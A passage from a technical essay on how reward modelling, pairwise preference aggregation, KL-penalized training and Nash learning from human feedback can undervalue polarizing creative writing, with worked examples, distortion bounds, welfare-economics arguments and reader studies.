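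However, one judgement is a poor measure of what most readers think. Suppose a different random reader judges each of the three pairs in the example. The divisive work wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The agreeable work has the same chance of winning both of its own (0.4 × 0.9). The guarantee applies to whichever work wins its recorded comparisons, and that work is just as likely to be the agreeable one as the majority's favourite.

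When each pair has several judgements, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice. The fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks works by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. The divisive work beats both rivals and comes first, as it does by average utility. But a work that a share p of readers rank above everything and the rest below everything now needs p > 1/2 to beat a compromise, however good the compromise is. At p = 0.6 it would beat a compromise at the 90th percentile, while at p = 0.3 it would lose to every other work in the pool, including those that the Borda count placed below it. Majority labels also exaggerate narrow results. With enough judgements per pair, the medium summary, which has a 50.3% win rate against each of the others, would be recorded as the winner every time.

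## When a minority's love outweighs a majority's dislike

Each way of collecting and pooling judgements sets its own minimum for how many enthusiasts a polarizing story needs. To tell whether a minimum is too high, we need the one that average utility sets. The formula for average ratings also works with utilities in place of marks. If enthusiasts value the polarizing story at a, other readers value it at −b, and everyone values the compromise at c, the polarizing story has the higher average when

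share of enthusiasts > (b + c)/(a + b).

The numerator is what a reader who dislikes the polarizing story loses by getting it instead of the compromise. The denominator is the difference between the two groups' utilities for the polarizing story. For P, where a is 10 and b and c are both 1, the fraction equals the 18% found earlier.

### Where each method goes wrong

With the utilities of P and C held fixed, the methods require these shares:

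| Method | Enthusiasts P needs | Shares at which P loses but gives more enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 18% | None |
| Pairwise choices, β = 0.1 | 19% | 18% to 19% |
| Pairwise choices, β = 1 | 43% | 18% to 43% |
| Perfectly sharp pairwise choices | 50% | 18% to 50% |
| Borda count, bell-shaped pool with standard deviation 2 | 55% | 18% to 55% |
| Ratings cut off at 1 and 5 | 67% | 18% to 67% |

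All six methods choose C when fewer than 18% of readers are enthusiasts, and all choose P when more than 67% are. Wrongly choosing C loses the most average utility when the share of enthusiasts is just below the threshold at which a method switches to P. With 49% enthusiasts, a majority vote still picks C, which has an average utility of 1, although P's is 4.4.

The ranges shift with the strength of feeling. Here the compromise is still worth 1 to everyone:

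| Enthusiasts' utility | Other readers' utility | Share needed, average utility | Share needed, cut-off ratings | Share needed, sharp choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 18% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | −1 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | −5 | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | −10 | 55% | 75% | 50% |

A majority vote sets the right threshold only when an enthusiast gains as much from the polarizing story as another reader loses, as in the third row, where both amounts are 2. In the fourth row, enthusiasts gain only 1, which leads to the opposite error. If 60% of readers are enthusiasts, the polarizing story wins the vote even though its average utility of 0.8 is lower than the compromise's. Ratings are accurate in this row because every reader's utility fits on the scale.

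If enthusiasts remain 30% of readers, their love must rise by 7/3 units to offset each further unit of dislike among the others. P's enthusiasts value it at 10, so it keeps its lead if it slightly bores the other readers, but loses it once their utility falls to about −2.9.

### Readers who can stop

So far we have assumed that everyone reads P to the end. If the readers who dislike it can stop without losing anything, they get 0 instead of −1. P's average then rises from 2.3 to 3.0, and the required share falls to c/a, or 10%.

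If finishing a story gives a reader utility u, being able to stop gives them the larger of u and 0. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, spreading utilities around the same mean can raise the average but never lower it. A story worth 1 to everybody averages 1. If half of the readers value it at 5 and half at −3, the average is still 1 if everyone finishes, but 2.5 if the second half can stop. At 10 and −8, it would be 5 with stopping. The spread raises the average only if it pushes some readers below zero, so a story worth 1.5 to half and 0.5 to the other half still averages 1.

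Unlike the earlier scoring functions, this curve describes what readers get from a story rather than what they report. An annotator paid to read P to the last page has an experience worth −1 and may report it accurately, but that rating understates P's value to people who would have stopped on page three. Letting annotators stop early doesn't solve the problem, because if those who gave up on P rated it 3, as an indifferent reader would, P would still need 50% enthusiasts to match C's average rating of 4.

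Readers usually have to read some of a story to find out that it is a poor fit. If they lose k units by reading those pages, the required share is (k + c)/(a + k), which is 14% when k is 0.5. Readers who would have loved the second half of a difficult novel may also stop too early, and P falls behind C if more than two thirds of its enthusiasts give up before they enjoy any of it.

Readers who dislike a work also can't always solve the problem by putting it down. A pupil has to finish an assigned book. Someone who asks an assistant for a wedding speech and gets a single, very odd reply can stop reading, but still needs a speech. A scene that deeply upsets a reader may have done its harm before the reader closes the book.

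Whether choosing a polarizing option does harm can depend on whether the people who dislike it can avoid it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people value an option at 1, the rest value it at −M, and everyone values an "outside option" at 0. Ordinary reward modelling chooses the first option however large M is. If M is 10 and the 30% have to accept the result, the average value is −2.3. If they could take the outside option instead, the average would be 0.7, and the reward model would have chosen correctly.

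### Two stories instead of one

Readers who dislike P can often read something else. If C is also available, they read C, and the average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. Their dislike of P no longer lowers the average, so adding P when C is already available helps however few readers love P. Adding another compromise, worth 1.1 to everyone, would raise the average by only 0.1. P is the better addition once just over 1% of readers love it.

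Offering readers a choice of two polarizing stories can beat offering a compromise, even when the compromise is the best single story. Suppose readers split into two equal camps, and each camp values its own story at 4 and the other camp's at −3. Either story alone averages 0.5, so a compromise that everyone values at 1 should win if everyone must read the same thing. If both stories are available, every reader can choose the one they value at 4. In general, if each camp values its own story at a and the other's at −b, and everyone values the compromise at c, one polarizing story alone beats the compromise only when (a − b)/2 > c, while offering both beats it whenever a > c.

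The same reasoning applies to the camps at −1 and +1 on a line. Under squared distance, the best single story was at the midpoint, with an average rating of −1. A story at each pole gives everyone a perfect match and raises the average to 0. The best single story depends on the shape of the rating curve, but two stories at the poles beat the midpoint under any curve that falls with distance.

The pair beats the compromise only if enough readers find the right story. If a share e of them finish the wrong one, e must be below (a − c)/(a + b), which is 3/7, or 43%, in the example. Picking at random would send half of them to the wrong story, so readers need a blurb, a genre label or some freedom to stop and switch.

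A reward model that scores one text at a time can't measure this advantage. Even if it learned average utility perfectly, it would give each of the two stories 0.5 and the compromise 1. A developer who filled both places on the menu with the highest-scoring texts would offer two compromises, because a text's score doesn't depend on which readers the other text already serves.

### What book sales suggest

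Bookshop customers can leave a book on the shelf and buy another. In *How Does the Variance of Product Ratings Matter?*, Sun (2012) studies how they respond when earlier buyers disagree. In her model, a book has a quality v, which every reader enjoys, and a mismatch cost t, which measures how quickly enjoyment falls as a reader's taste gets further from the book. A reader at distance x who pays price p gets v − tx − p, and one who doesn't buy gets 0. Early buyers publish their enjoyment, v − tx, as a rating.

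Later readers see the average rating M and the variance V. The model spreads ratings evenly between the worst-matched buyer's and the best-matched buyer's, so later readers can work out that the best match is worth M + √(3V). For a given average, more disagreement therefore implies that the right reader would enjoy the book more. It also implies a higher mismatch cost. Once the seller has adjusted the price, later demand is

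D/4 × (M/√(3V) + 1),

where D is the share of early consumers who bought. Demand rises with variance only if M is negative. (Zero here is a point on the model's scale, and a real rating scale would put the threshold elsewhere.) When the average is low, few people want the book, and disagreement tells well-matched readers that it may suit them. When the average is high, most people are already interested, and disagreement puts off those who were nearly undecided.

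Sun tested this on 667 books from a random list of bestsellers published between 2002 and 2006. She recorded their ratings, prices and sales ranks at Amazon and Barnes & Noble in January 2009 and again in May. For each book, she compared the change in ratings with the change in the gap between its two sales ranks. This difference-in-differences design removes the effects of anything constant about a book, such as its author's fame, and of any constant preference for it among one shop's customers.

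A wider spread of Amazon ratings raised a book's relative sales on Amazon if its average rating was below about 4.1 stars, as it was for 35% of the books, and lowered them if the average was higher. When Sun left out the interaction between average and spread, neither had a statistically significant effect, because the spread's two opposite effects offset each other. The estimates for Barnes & Noble's ratings were not significant in any version of the analysis, perhaps because those ratings barely changed.

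P's ratings on the cut-off scale average 2.9, with a standard deviation of 1.37, so P is well inside the range where spread helps. With these numbers, Sun's estimates give P a relative sales rank about 10% worse than C's. A book with P's average and no spread would have a rank almost three times as bad as P's. By this rough calculation, letting buyers see that a book divides its readers almost cancels the penalty from its low average. The calculation is a stretch because C has no spread, while the books' Amazon ratings had an average standard deviation of 1.4 in January and 1.0 in May.

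There are other reasons for caution. Amazon's average ratings rose from 3.6 to 4.2 between the two dates while the number of reviews per book fell, and Sun suspects that the site was deleting reviews, mostly low ones. Some of the changes in spread may therefore reflect deletions rather than new opinions. The bounded scale could also contribute to the pattern, because a book averaging 4.5 can't have ratings more than half a star above its average, so a wide spread mainly means that some ratings were very low. Finally, a sale shows only that someone expected to enjoy a book, not whether they did.

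In *On the Simple Economics of Advertising, Marketing, and Product Design*, Johnson and Myatt (2006) find that in many settings profit is a U-shaped function of how widely consumers' valuations vary, so a seller may prefer either very little disagreement or a great deal. They associate low variation with mass-market supply and high variation with niche production.

A small example shows where the U comes from. Suppose readers would pay 3 for a book on average, but half would pay s more than that and half s less. The seller can charge 3 − s and sell to everybody, or charge 3 + s and sell to half:

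| s | Revenue per reader, selling to all | Revenue per reader, selling to half | Best revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | No sale above zero | 4 | 4 |

A little disagreement among readers lowers revenue because the seller has to cut the price to keep the less keen half. With enough disagreement, the seller stops trying to sell to that half and charges the enthusiasts more. A developer who sends one story to everybody can't do this, so they face all the dislike that a niche publisher avoids. Revenue also differs from enjoyment, because a seller who charges every enthusiast exactly what the book is worth to them leaves them no better off than if they had not bought it.

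### Whether one reader's 10 equals another's

The case for P depends on adding the enthusiasts' enjoyment to the other readers' dislike, so both must be measured in the same unit. John Harsanyi, the economist who did most to defend such sums, begins *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) with the example of someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. That person has to compare how much each friend would gain, but not how happy each friend is overall. Similarly, the sum for P uses only the 9 units that an enthusiast gains over C and the 2 that another reader loses.

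A rule that favours the worst-off reader, as in John Rawls's theory of justice, instead requires comparing readers' levels of well-being. If P leaves the readers who dislike it at −1 and C leaves everyone at 1, C ranks higher under that rule, however much the enthusiasts would gain from P.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* credits Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding utilities, which earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken for granted. His best-known argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The last assumption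 makes social utility depend only on the list of individual utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person, and society, the average of the two outcomes' utilities. Apart from an added constant, weighted sums are the only functions of the list that respect all such averages. Aouad and colleagues cite this theorem to justify average utility as their standard.

Critics such as Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected that utilities derived from lotteries only express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. A reader who hates risk may enjoy P as much as one who doesn't, yet be assigned a different utility for it.

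The theorem also leaves the weights open. An enthusiast would rather toss a coin between P and no story than have C for certain, which shows that they gain more by moving from C to P than from no story to C. But multiplying all of their utilities by ten would change none of these choices. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that each person's unit is arbitrary. We can't say from utility functions alone that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

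For P, the comparison needn't be exact. If one of an enthusiast's units is worth w of another reader's, P wins when

0.3 × 9 × w > 0.7 × 2,

so w must be above 0.52. P therefore stays ahead even if the assumed scale overstates the enthusiasts' feelings by a factor of 1.9. But a developer would still need some evidence that the true factor is smaller than that.

Harsanyi thought such evidence was usually available. People's tastes differ because of their genes, upbringing and experience, and he supposed that common psychological laws connect these causes to utility. Our estimates of those laws are poor, so we will often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. He made an exception for a case very like P. If a group claims to love an esoteric kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy, he wrote, there may be no way to tell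 whether their enjoyment is great and genuine or they are deceiving themselves. He was reassured that few personal and political decisions depend on such cases, but a developer training a model to write fiction would meet them all the time.

Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparisons, using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest noticeable improvement counts the same for everyone, one could in principle count how many steps separate P from C for each reader. If each enthusiast preferred P by nine steps and each of the others preferred C by two, P would come out ahead. But a reader who notices finer differences would count for more, and it's unclear that this is fair.

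People who reject all interpersonal comparisons can't rank the two stories, since some readers prefer one and some prefer the other, so their view doesn't tell a developer which one to train for. A vote would not avoid the problem, because it treats every reader's preference as equally strong.

Another reply is to choose the units so that every reader has an equal say. Relative utilitarianism does this by giving each person's best and worst options the same values, so the majority decides when P and C are the only options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's objection that other rules are just as symmetric, such as setting the worst option at 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1. In the earlier case with a third story, Z, which the majority hated, stretching each reader's scale from 0 to 1 gives the majority's preference for C over P a strength of 0.18, while Sen's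 alternative gives it 0.10. An enthusiast's preference for P has a strength of 1 under both.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalize the variance of each party's utilities. They also want to do this across all the choices a person might face, partly because rescaling for each choice separately can lead to cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They focus on weighing rival moral theories, but they think the arguments are also relevant to comparing people.

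With equal say in this broader sense, P wins as long as the standard deviation of the enthusiasts' utilities for stories in general is less than 1.9 times that of the other readers. For example, P wins if the two standard deviations are 4 and 3, but C wins narrowly if they are 6 and 3. Readers who love P but are moderate about most fiction keep most of their influence, while readers who report extreme feelings about everything lose some of theirs.

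Training on pooled choices may already do something similar. Aouad and colleagues study a reward that is a weighted sum of a text's features. They assume that readers' utilities have the same form and that the feature differences between compared texts follow a bell curve. The fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted average of readers' utilities, with less weight on readers whose choices are more predictable. They conclude that the readers who care most are ignored in the limit, but their formula implies a milder effect. If a reader's already strong preferences double in strength, about half as many pairs are close enough to leave that reader in doubt, so the weight halves. The weight times the utility therefore levels off instead of vanishing, and readers with very sharp preferences end up with roughly equal influence, much as if the developer had equalized their variances. A reward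 model that can give any text any score follows readers' percentiles instead, as the Borda result showed.

Any such rescaling can be manipulated. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about related research, notes that every normalization that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying unless one party dictates the result. A fan of P could claim to be indifferent between all the other stories. This would lower the fan's apparent variance and give their preference for P more weight.

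Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and this applies even when everyone is honest. As a grows, the share of enthusiasts required, (b + c)/(a + b), approaches zero. If enthusiasts valued a story at 1,000, two readers in a thousand would be enough to impose it on everybody else. The danger is much smaller for P, which has 30% enthusiasts and only mild opposition. If the developer capped utilities at 6, P would still win by 1.1 to 1. A story that one reader in a hundred values at 300 and the rest at −1 beats C by 2 to 1 on exact utilities, but with the cap it would drop to −0.9 and lose.

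## How much is lost when the learned score is maximized

A reward model that scores C slightly above P does harm only when the developer trains the language model to raise the learned score. Training can then turn a small gap in reward into a large difference in how often the model writes each kind of story.

### Small gaps and strong training

The developer maximizes the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Shirali and colleagues give the solution, which is well known:

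new probability of a story = starting probability × exp(reward/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other model does better, call the model in this formula the target. A little algebra shows that what the developer is maximizing equals λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence from the target. Z is the same whichever model the developer picks, and the divergence is zero only for the target itself.

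Z cancels when we compare two stories, so training multiplies the odds of P against C by exp((r(P) − r(C))/λ). With β = 1, the fitted reward is about 0.475 lower for P than for C. If λ is 0.1, the exponent is −4.75 and the odds of P fall by a factor of about 116. If the reward equaled average utility instead, P would lead by 1.3 and its odds would rise by a factor of about 442,000.

Suppose that the starting model writes P and C equally often:

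| λ | P's share, learned reward | Resulting average utility | P's share, reward equal to average utility | Resulting average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 1.63 | 53% | 1.69 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.50 | 79% | 2.02 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 1.22 | 99% | 2.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.01 | almost 100% | 2.30 |

Readers' average utility is 1.65 before training. Training on the learned reward lowers it at every λ, and stronger training lowers it more.

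Adjusting λ can't solve this. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) explains that as the penalty approaches zero, the result is plain maximization over the texts that the starting model can produce, and as the penalty becomes very large, the model stays as it was. In between, the formula gives the highest average reward available for each amount of KL divergence. If the reward has P and C in the wrong order, the formula efficiently optimizes for the wrong goal at every λ.

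A penalty limits how much training favors a narrow winner. In the earlier example of the three summaries, the medium one won only 50.3% of its comparisons, so its reward is about 0.013 higher. If the model starts by writing each length equally often, training with λ = 0.1 raises the medium summary's share from 33% to only 36%. With λ = 0.01 the share rises to 64%, and with no penalty the model writes only medium summaries.

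The Borda count determines only the order of the rewards, but with a penalty, as Aouad and colleagues note, the outcome depends on more than their order. For example, three equally common stories might have rewards of 0, 9 and 10 under one reward model and 0, 1 and 10 under another. With λ = 5, the middle story's share is 42% under the first model and 13% under the second.

The penalty also favours whatever the starting model already writes. If that model produces C 99 times in 100, even a reward equal to average utility raises P's share only from 1% to 3.6% at λ = 1. P becomes the more common story only if λ is below about 0.28.

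### Choosing the best of several drafts

Best-of-n selection amplifies small differences in reward without any training. If the model writes P and C equally often and C has the higher reward, the developer keeps P only when every candidate is P. That happens 6% of the time with four candidates and 0.4% of the time with eight. If the developer could select by average utility, the developer would keep P 94% and 99.6% of the time.

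This method uses only the order of the scores, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. Medium summaries have a tiny lead, so the developer keeps one whenever it is among the candidates. With eight candidates and the three lengths equally common, that happens 96% of the time.

Those figures assume that every story of a given kind gets the same score. The scores of real drafts vary, which weakens the effect. Suppose the scores of polarizing stories and compromises both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 0.475 apart. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts is then a polarizing story about 23% of the time.

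Under the formula for KL-penalized training, the odds of a polarizing story still fall by a factor of 116 at λ = 0.1, even with equal spreads. But at the formula's optimum, the typical story would score ten standard deviations above the starting average. The model would almost never write such a story by chance, so I expect actual training to stop well short of it.

### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio called *distortion*. It is the highest average utility any model could achieve, divided by the average utility a given method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 5 means some population gets a fifth of the enjoyment it could have had.

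The ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. Choosing C instead of P gives a ratio of 2.3 on the scale used so far, but 1.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the same two averages are 0.30 and 0.18. Gölz and colleagues use the 0-to-1 scale, which fixes the zero and rules out negative averages. Rescaling from 11 units to 1 also multiplies β by 11, so β = 1 in the two-story example corresponds to β = 11 here.

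All readers again share the same β, and the number of comparisons grows without limit, so none of the loss comes from having too little data. If each reader makes only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 once β is large. For reward fitting followed by maximization without a KL penalty, they prove a higher minimum, which approaches β, and a maximum equal to the square of the formula above:

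| β | Chance of choosing a work worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee for any method | Reward fitting, at least | Reward fitting, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The formula for the best guarantee is a ratio of two slopes of the logistic curve. The curve is steepest for faint preferences, where its slope is 1/4. For a preference of a full unit, the average slope is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, which is 0.107 at β = 4.6. A given amount of utility therefore moves the win rate up to 2.34 times as much when it comes from many faint preferences as when it comes from a few strong ones. Gölz and colleagues reach the bound with the population described earlier, whose comparisons all look like coin tosses.

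Reward fitting does worse because a common rival can hide how much readers like a work. The following numbers fit the construction by Gölz and colleagues at β = 10:

| Work | Utility for 9.1% of readers | Utility for 8.2% of readers | Utility for 82.7% of readers | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beloved | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.146 |
| Common | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Faintly liked | 0 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.019 |

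Suppose the common work makes up at least 96% of the comparison pool, and the other two works are equally rare. Readers in the first column like the beloved work a great deal but like the common work even more, so they count against the beloved work in nearly all recorded comparisons. The beloved work wins just under 50% of its comparisons with the common work, while the faintly liked work wins 50.2% of its own. The faintly liked work gets the highest reward, although the beloved work gives more than seven times as much enjoyment.

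### When a limit on change makes the loss worse

In the worst case, the KL penalty can make the damage worse, even though it keeps the model near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues replace the penalty with a fixed limit on KL divergence, and show that every optimum under a penalty is also the optimum under some limit. When they compare the trained model with the best model inside the same limit, the distortion of reward fitting can grow exponentially with β.

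Their construction has three works. One could think of them as a masterpiece, a pleasant story and a cult story. With β = 10, suitable utilities are:

| Work | Utility for 99.98% of readers | Utility for 0.02% of readers | Average utility | Win rate against the masterpiece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masterpiece | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | |
| Pleasant story | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.022% |
| Cult story | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.025% |

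The masterpiece is 25,000 times as common in the comparison pool as either of the other stories, so the developer learns about those two almost entirely from comparisons with it. Both nearly always lose, and the pleasant story's small appeal barely raises its chance of winning. But the two readers in 10,000 who love the cult story choose it almost every time, so it gets the higher reward. In a direct comparison, 73% of readers would choose the pleasant story, but the data contain too few of these comparisons to change the result.

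Without a KL limit, the model would write only the masterpiece, which has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model almost never writes the masterpiece and writes the two ordinary stories equally often. A KL limit of log 2 is just enough for the model to drop one of the ordinary stories, and far too little to make the masterpiece common. The model drops the pleasant story, and average utility ends up near 0.0002, about 500 times lower than the 0.1 that was available.

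This error favours a polarizing work over a compromise, the reverse of what happens to P, so a large distortion doesn't show that a method penalizes polarizing works. The example also depends on an extremely lopsided pool. If devotees make up 1% of readers and the masterpiece is 100 times as common as the other works, the same mistake loses a factor of about 10.

The loss can be even greater if the developer doesn't draw the two works in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that for some ways of choosing pairs, reward fitting has unbounded distortion at every β. They find this concerning for Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows users more comparisons involving new and highly ranked models.

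### Nash learning from human feedback

Gölz and colleagues show that a different method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the best possible guarantee. The method, which they credit to Munos and colleagues, treats training as a game rather than fitting a reward to individual works. In the game, two models each write a story and a random reader picks one. The developer looks for a model that no rival within the KL limit beats on average. Without the limit, this is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which may choose a random mixture of works.

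The guarantee follows from the two slopes. The game is symmetric, so the Nash model wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted rival, including the model with the highest average utility. For utilities between 0 and 1, the win rate of one model against another satisfies

win rate − 1/2 ≤ β × (1/4 × its average utility − s × the rival's average utility),

where s is the average slope (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. If the reader prefers the first story, the logistic curve lies below its tangent, which has slope 1/4. If the reader prefers the second, the curve lies below a straight line with slope s. Since the Nash model's win rate is at least one half, the right side can't be negative, and its average utility is at least 4s times the best possible. Dividing 1 by 4s gives the formula for the best guarantee. Nothing in the argument depends on how common each work is in the comparison pool, so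 the guarantee survives the lopsided pools that mislead reward fitting.

In the example with the beloved, common and faintly liked works, each one narrowly loses to one of the others. The Nash model writes the common work about 95% of the time and the beloved one about 4%. Its average utility is 0.093, so the best work's average utility is 1.6 times as high, instead of more than 7 times.

Nash learning does not help P, however. With only two stories, the model that no rival can beat always writes the story with the higher win rate. At β = 1, C wins 62% of comparisons, so the Nash model writes only C. It would also write only medium summaries, since these narrowly beat both other lengths. Both choices are consistent with the guarantee, which at β = 11 on the 0-to-1 scale allows a loss by a factor of up to 5.5. Choosing C over P loses a factor of 1.65.

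### Clipped rewards and matching data

The exponential loss depends on the gap between the comparison pool and what the starting model writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026) analyses a version of RLHF with *reward clipping*, in which the developer truncates the fitted rewards before training on them. According to Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, its result requires that both works in every comparison come independently from the starting model, that β is at least 1, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons for fitting the reward. The trained model's average utility is then at least c/β times the best available within the KL limit, for some constant c. The loss grows no faster than β, as with Nash learning, although the constant may be worse.

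When the pool and the starting model don't match, the loss depends on B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how common a work is in one and in the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that, over a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows in proportion to β × B, apart from logarithmic factors. Because B bounds a logarithm, even a ratio of 25,000 gives a B of only about 10.

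The masterpiece example shows how clipping can help. The pleasant story and the cult story both have fitted rewards more than 8 below the masterpiece's. If the developer raised every reward more than 5 below the masterpiece's to exactly 5 below it, the two stories would tie and the model would keep writing each half of the time. Average utility would be about 0.05, a loss by a factor of 2 instead of 500.

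But clipping rewards can at most shrink C's lead over P to zero. The lead also doesn't come from a mismatch between the compared pairs and the starting model's output. If the starting model writes P and C equally often and the developer draws every pair from it, C's fitted reward is still 0.475 higher.

The bound for the matched case in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* is weaker than the paper's lay summary suggests, which describes the resulting model as nearly as useful, on average, as the best possible one. At β = 10, no method that has one comparison per reader can guarantee more than a fifth of the best average utility, and a guarantee of the same order as that limit still allows a large loss.

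### Guarantees for groups of readers

So far, the model has treated every reader alike. Brodkey and colleagues instead assume the developer knows something about each reader, such as age or stated interests, and can use it to decide what to write for them. Their method, published in October 2026, requires a list of possibly overlapping groups, fixed in advance, and one comparison per reader.

The method keeps a separate mixture of works for each group. A reader who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of their mixtures, and the reader's choice then updates each of those mixtures. With enough data, no single mixture beats what a group's members receive, on average over that group. The argument from the two slopes then shows that each group's distortion, measured against the best single mixture for that group, has the same bound that Nash learning gives for the whole population.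 The number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

The bound improves when groups reflect taste. If all members of a group share a favourite work and the KL limit allows the model to write it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. A developer who could recognize P's enthusiasts as a group would give them P and everybody else C, producing the average utility of 3.7 found earlier. If the known facts about readers are unrelated to their taste, Brodkey and colleagues prove that the original worst-case bound still applies.

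The researchers tested the new method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, who belonged to six overlapping groups, one of which contained everyone. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person and measured distortion on people left out of training. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, which was better than Nash learning because Nash learning, which trains for everyone at once, raised average enjoyment in the whole population but lowered it in several of the groups.

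### Worst cases and ordinary sets of stories

A lower bound on distortion, like the earlier impossibility theorems, concerns only the worst population. An upper bound is more informative about real readers because it holds for every population that satisfies the assumptions. Neither bound estimates the loss on a typical set of stories.

Even with two stories, the worst-case loss can be much larger than the average loss. Suppose the utilities of P and C stay on the 0-to-1 scale and the share of enthusiasts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A majority vote does worst when the share is just below one half, where it loses a factor of 2.75. Averaged over all shares, the majority vote gives a utility of 0.466, while always choosing the better story would give 0.517, so the loss is only a factor of 1.11. The even spread of shares is an arbitrary assumption, but it shows how rare the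 worst case can be.

The size of β matters as much. Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as an illustration, the value at which a reader picks the worst option over the best 1% of the time. We found earlier that P loses to C when β is above 4.8. At 4.6, the learned reward would narrowly favour P, and training would amplify that correct preference.

The coffee ratings provide encouraging but limited evidence from real tastes. The simulated tasters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case where the theory sets no finite limit on distortion. Yet Nash learning's average distortion for the worst-off group was only 1.28, and because one of the groups was the whole population, the population's distortion can't have been higher on average. However, the KL limit kept both the trained policy and its benchmark fairly close to a random choice, since no policy could serve one coffee more than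 about 73% of the time. The ratings were also on a bounded scale, so they could have failed to capture the intensity of liking that puts P ahead of C.

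## What reader studies show about these conditions

Stories P and C are invented, so evidence that stories like P exist has to come from readers. Applying the formulas requires the share of readers who love a divisive story, the strength of feeling on each side, the resulting skew, and some evidence that the same people are repeatedly the enthusiasts. Five recent studies of creative writing each provide part of this evidence.

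### Twelve stories and 115 readers

In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro write 12 stories of about 400 words, on three topics in four tones: surreal, clinical, melancholic and witty. They recruited 115 people online to read one story each, which gave each story 8 to 11 readers. Readers rated their enjoyment and the story's creativity from 1 to 7, answered 11 more detailed questions, and then rated its creativity again.

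Stories with higher average creativity ratings had less spread in their ratings. The correlation between average and standard deviation was −0.71 for initial ratings and −0.74 for ratings after reflection. Readers largely agreed about stories averaging above 5.5 and disagreed more about those between 3.5 and 5.5. Sathya and colleagues conclude that a score of around 4.5 often hides polarization. If so, a developer who keeps only the stories with the highest averages would discard the divisive ones.

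These correlations are for creativity, which readers judged differently from enjoyment. In the researchers' regressions, empathy with the characters was the strongest predictor of enjoyment, with 21% of the weight, but had under 1% of the weight for creativity.

The scale could also produce much of the pattern. The Bhatia-Davis bound has little effect in this range, since the largest possible standard deviation falls only from 2.96 at an average of 4.5 to 2.60 at 5.5. But the top mark compresses ratings well before that bound matters. Suppose that readers' enjoyment of every story follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 marks, and that ratings stop at 1 and 7:

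| Average enjoyment, in marks | Average rating | Standard deviation of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Readers disagree equally about all four stories, yet the ratings show less disagreement about the better ones.

With such small groups, luck can produce the same pattern even if all 12 stories are identical. Suppose that 20% of readers would give any of them a 7, 30% a 6, 23% a 5, 12% a 4, 7% a 3, 5% a 2 and 3% a 1. A group that happens to include one of the few very low markers has both a lower average and a wider spread. For groups of ten, the correlation between a group's average and its variance is

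skewness / √(excess kurtosis + 2n/(n − 1)) = −0.88 / √(0.17 + 2.22) = −0.57,

where skewness measures how lopsided the ratings are, excess kurtosis how heavy their tails are, and n is the size of the group. The averages of 12 such groups would typically span about 1.6 marks.

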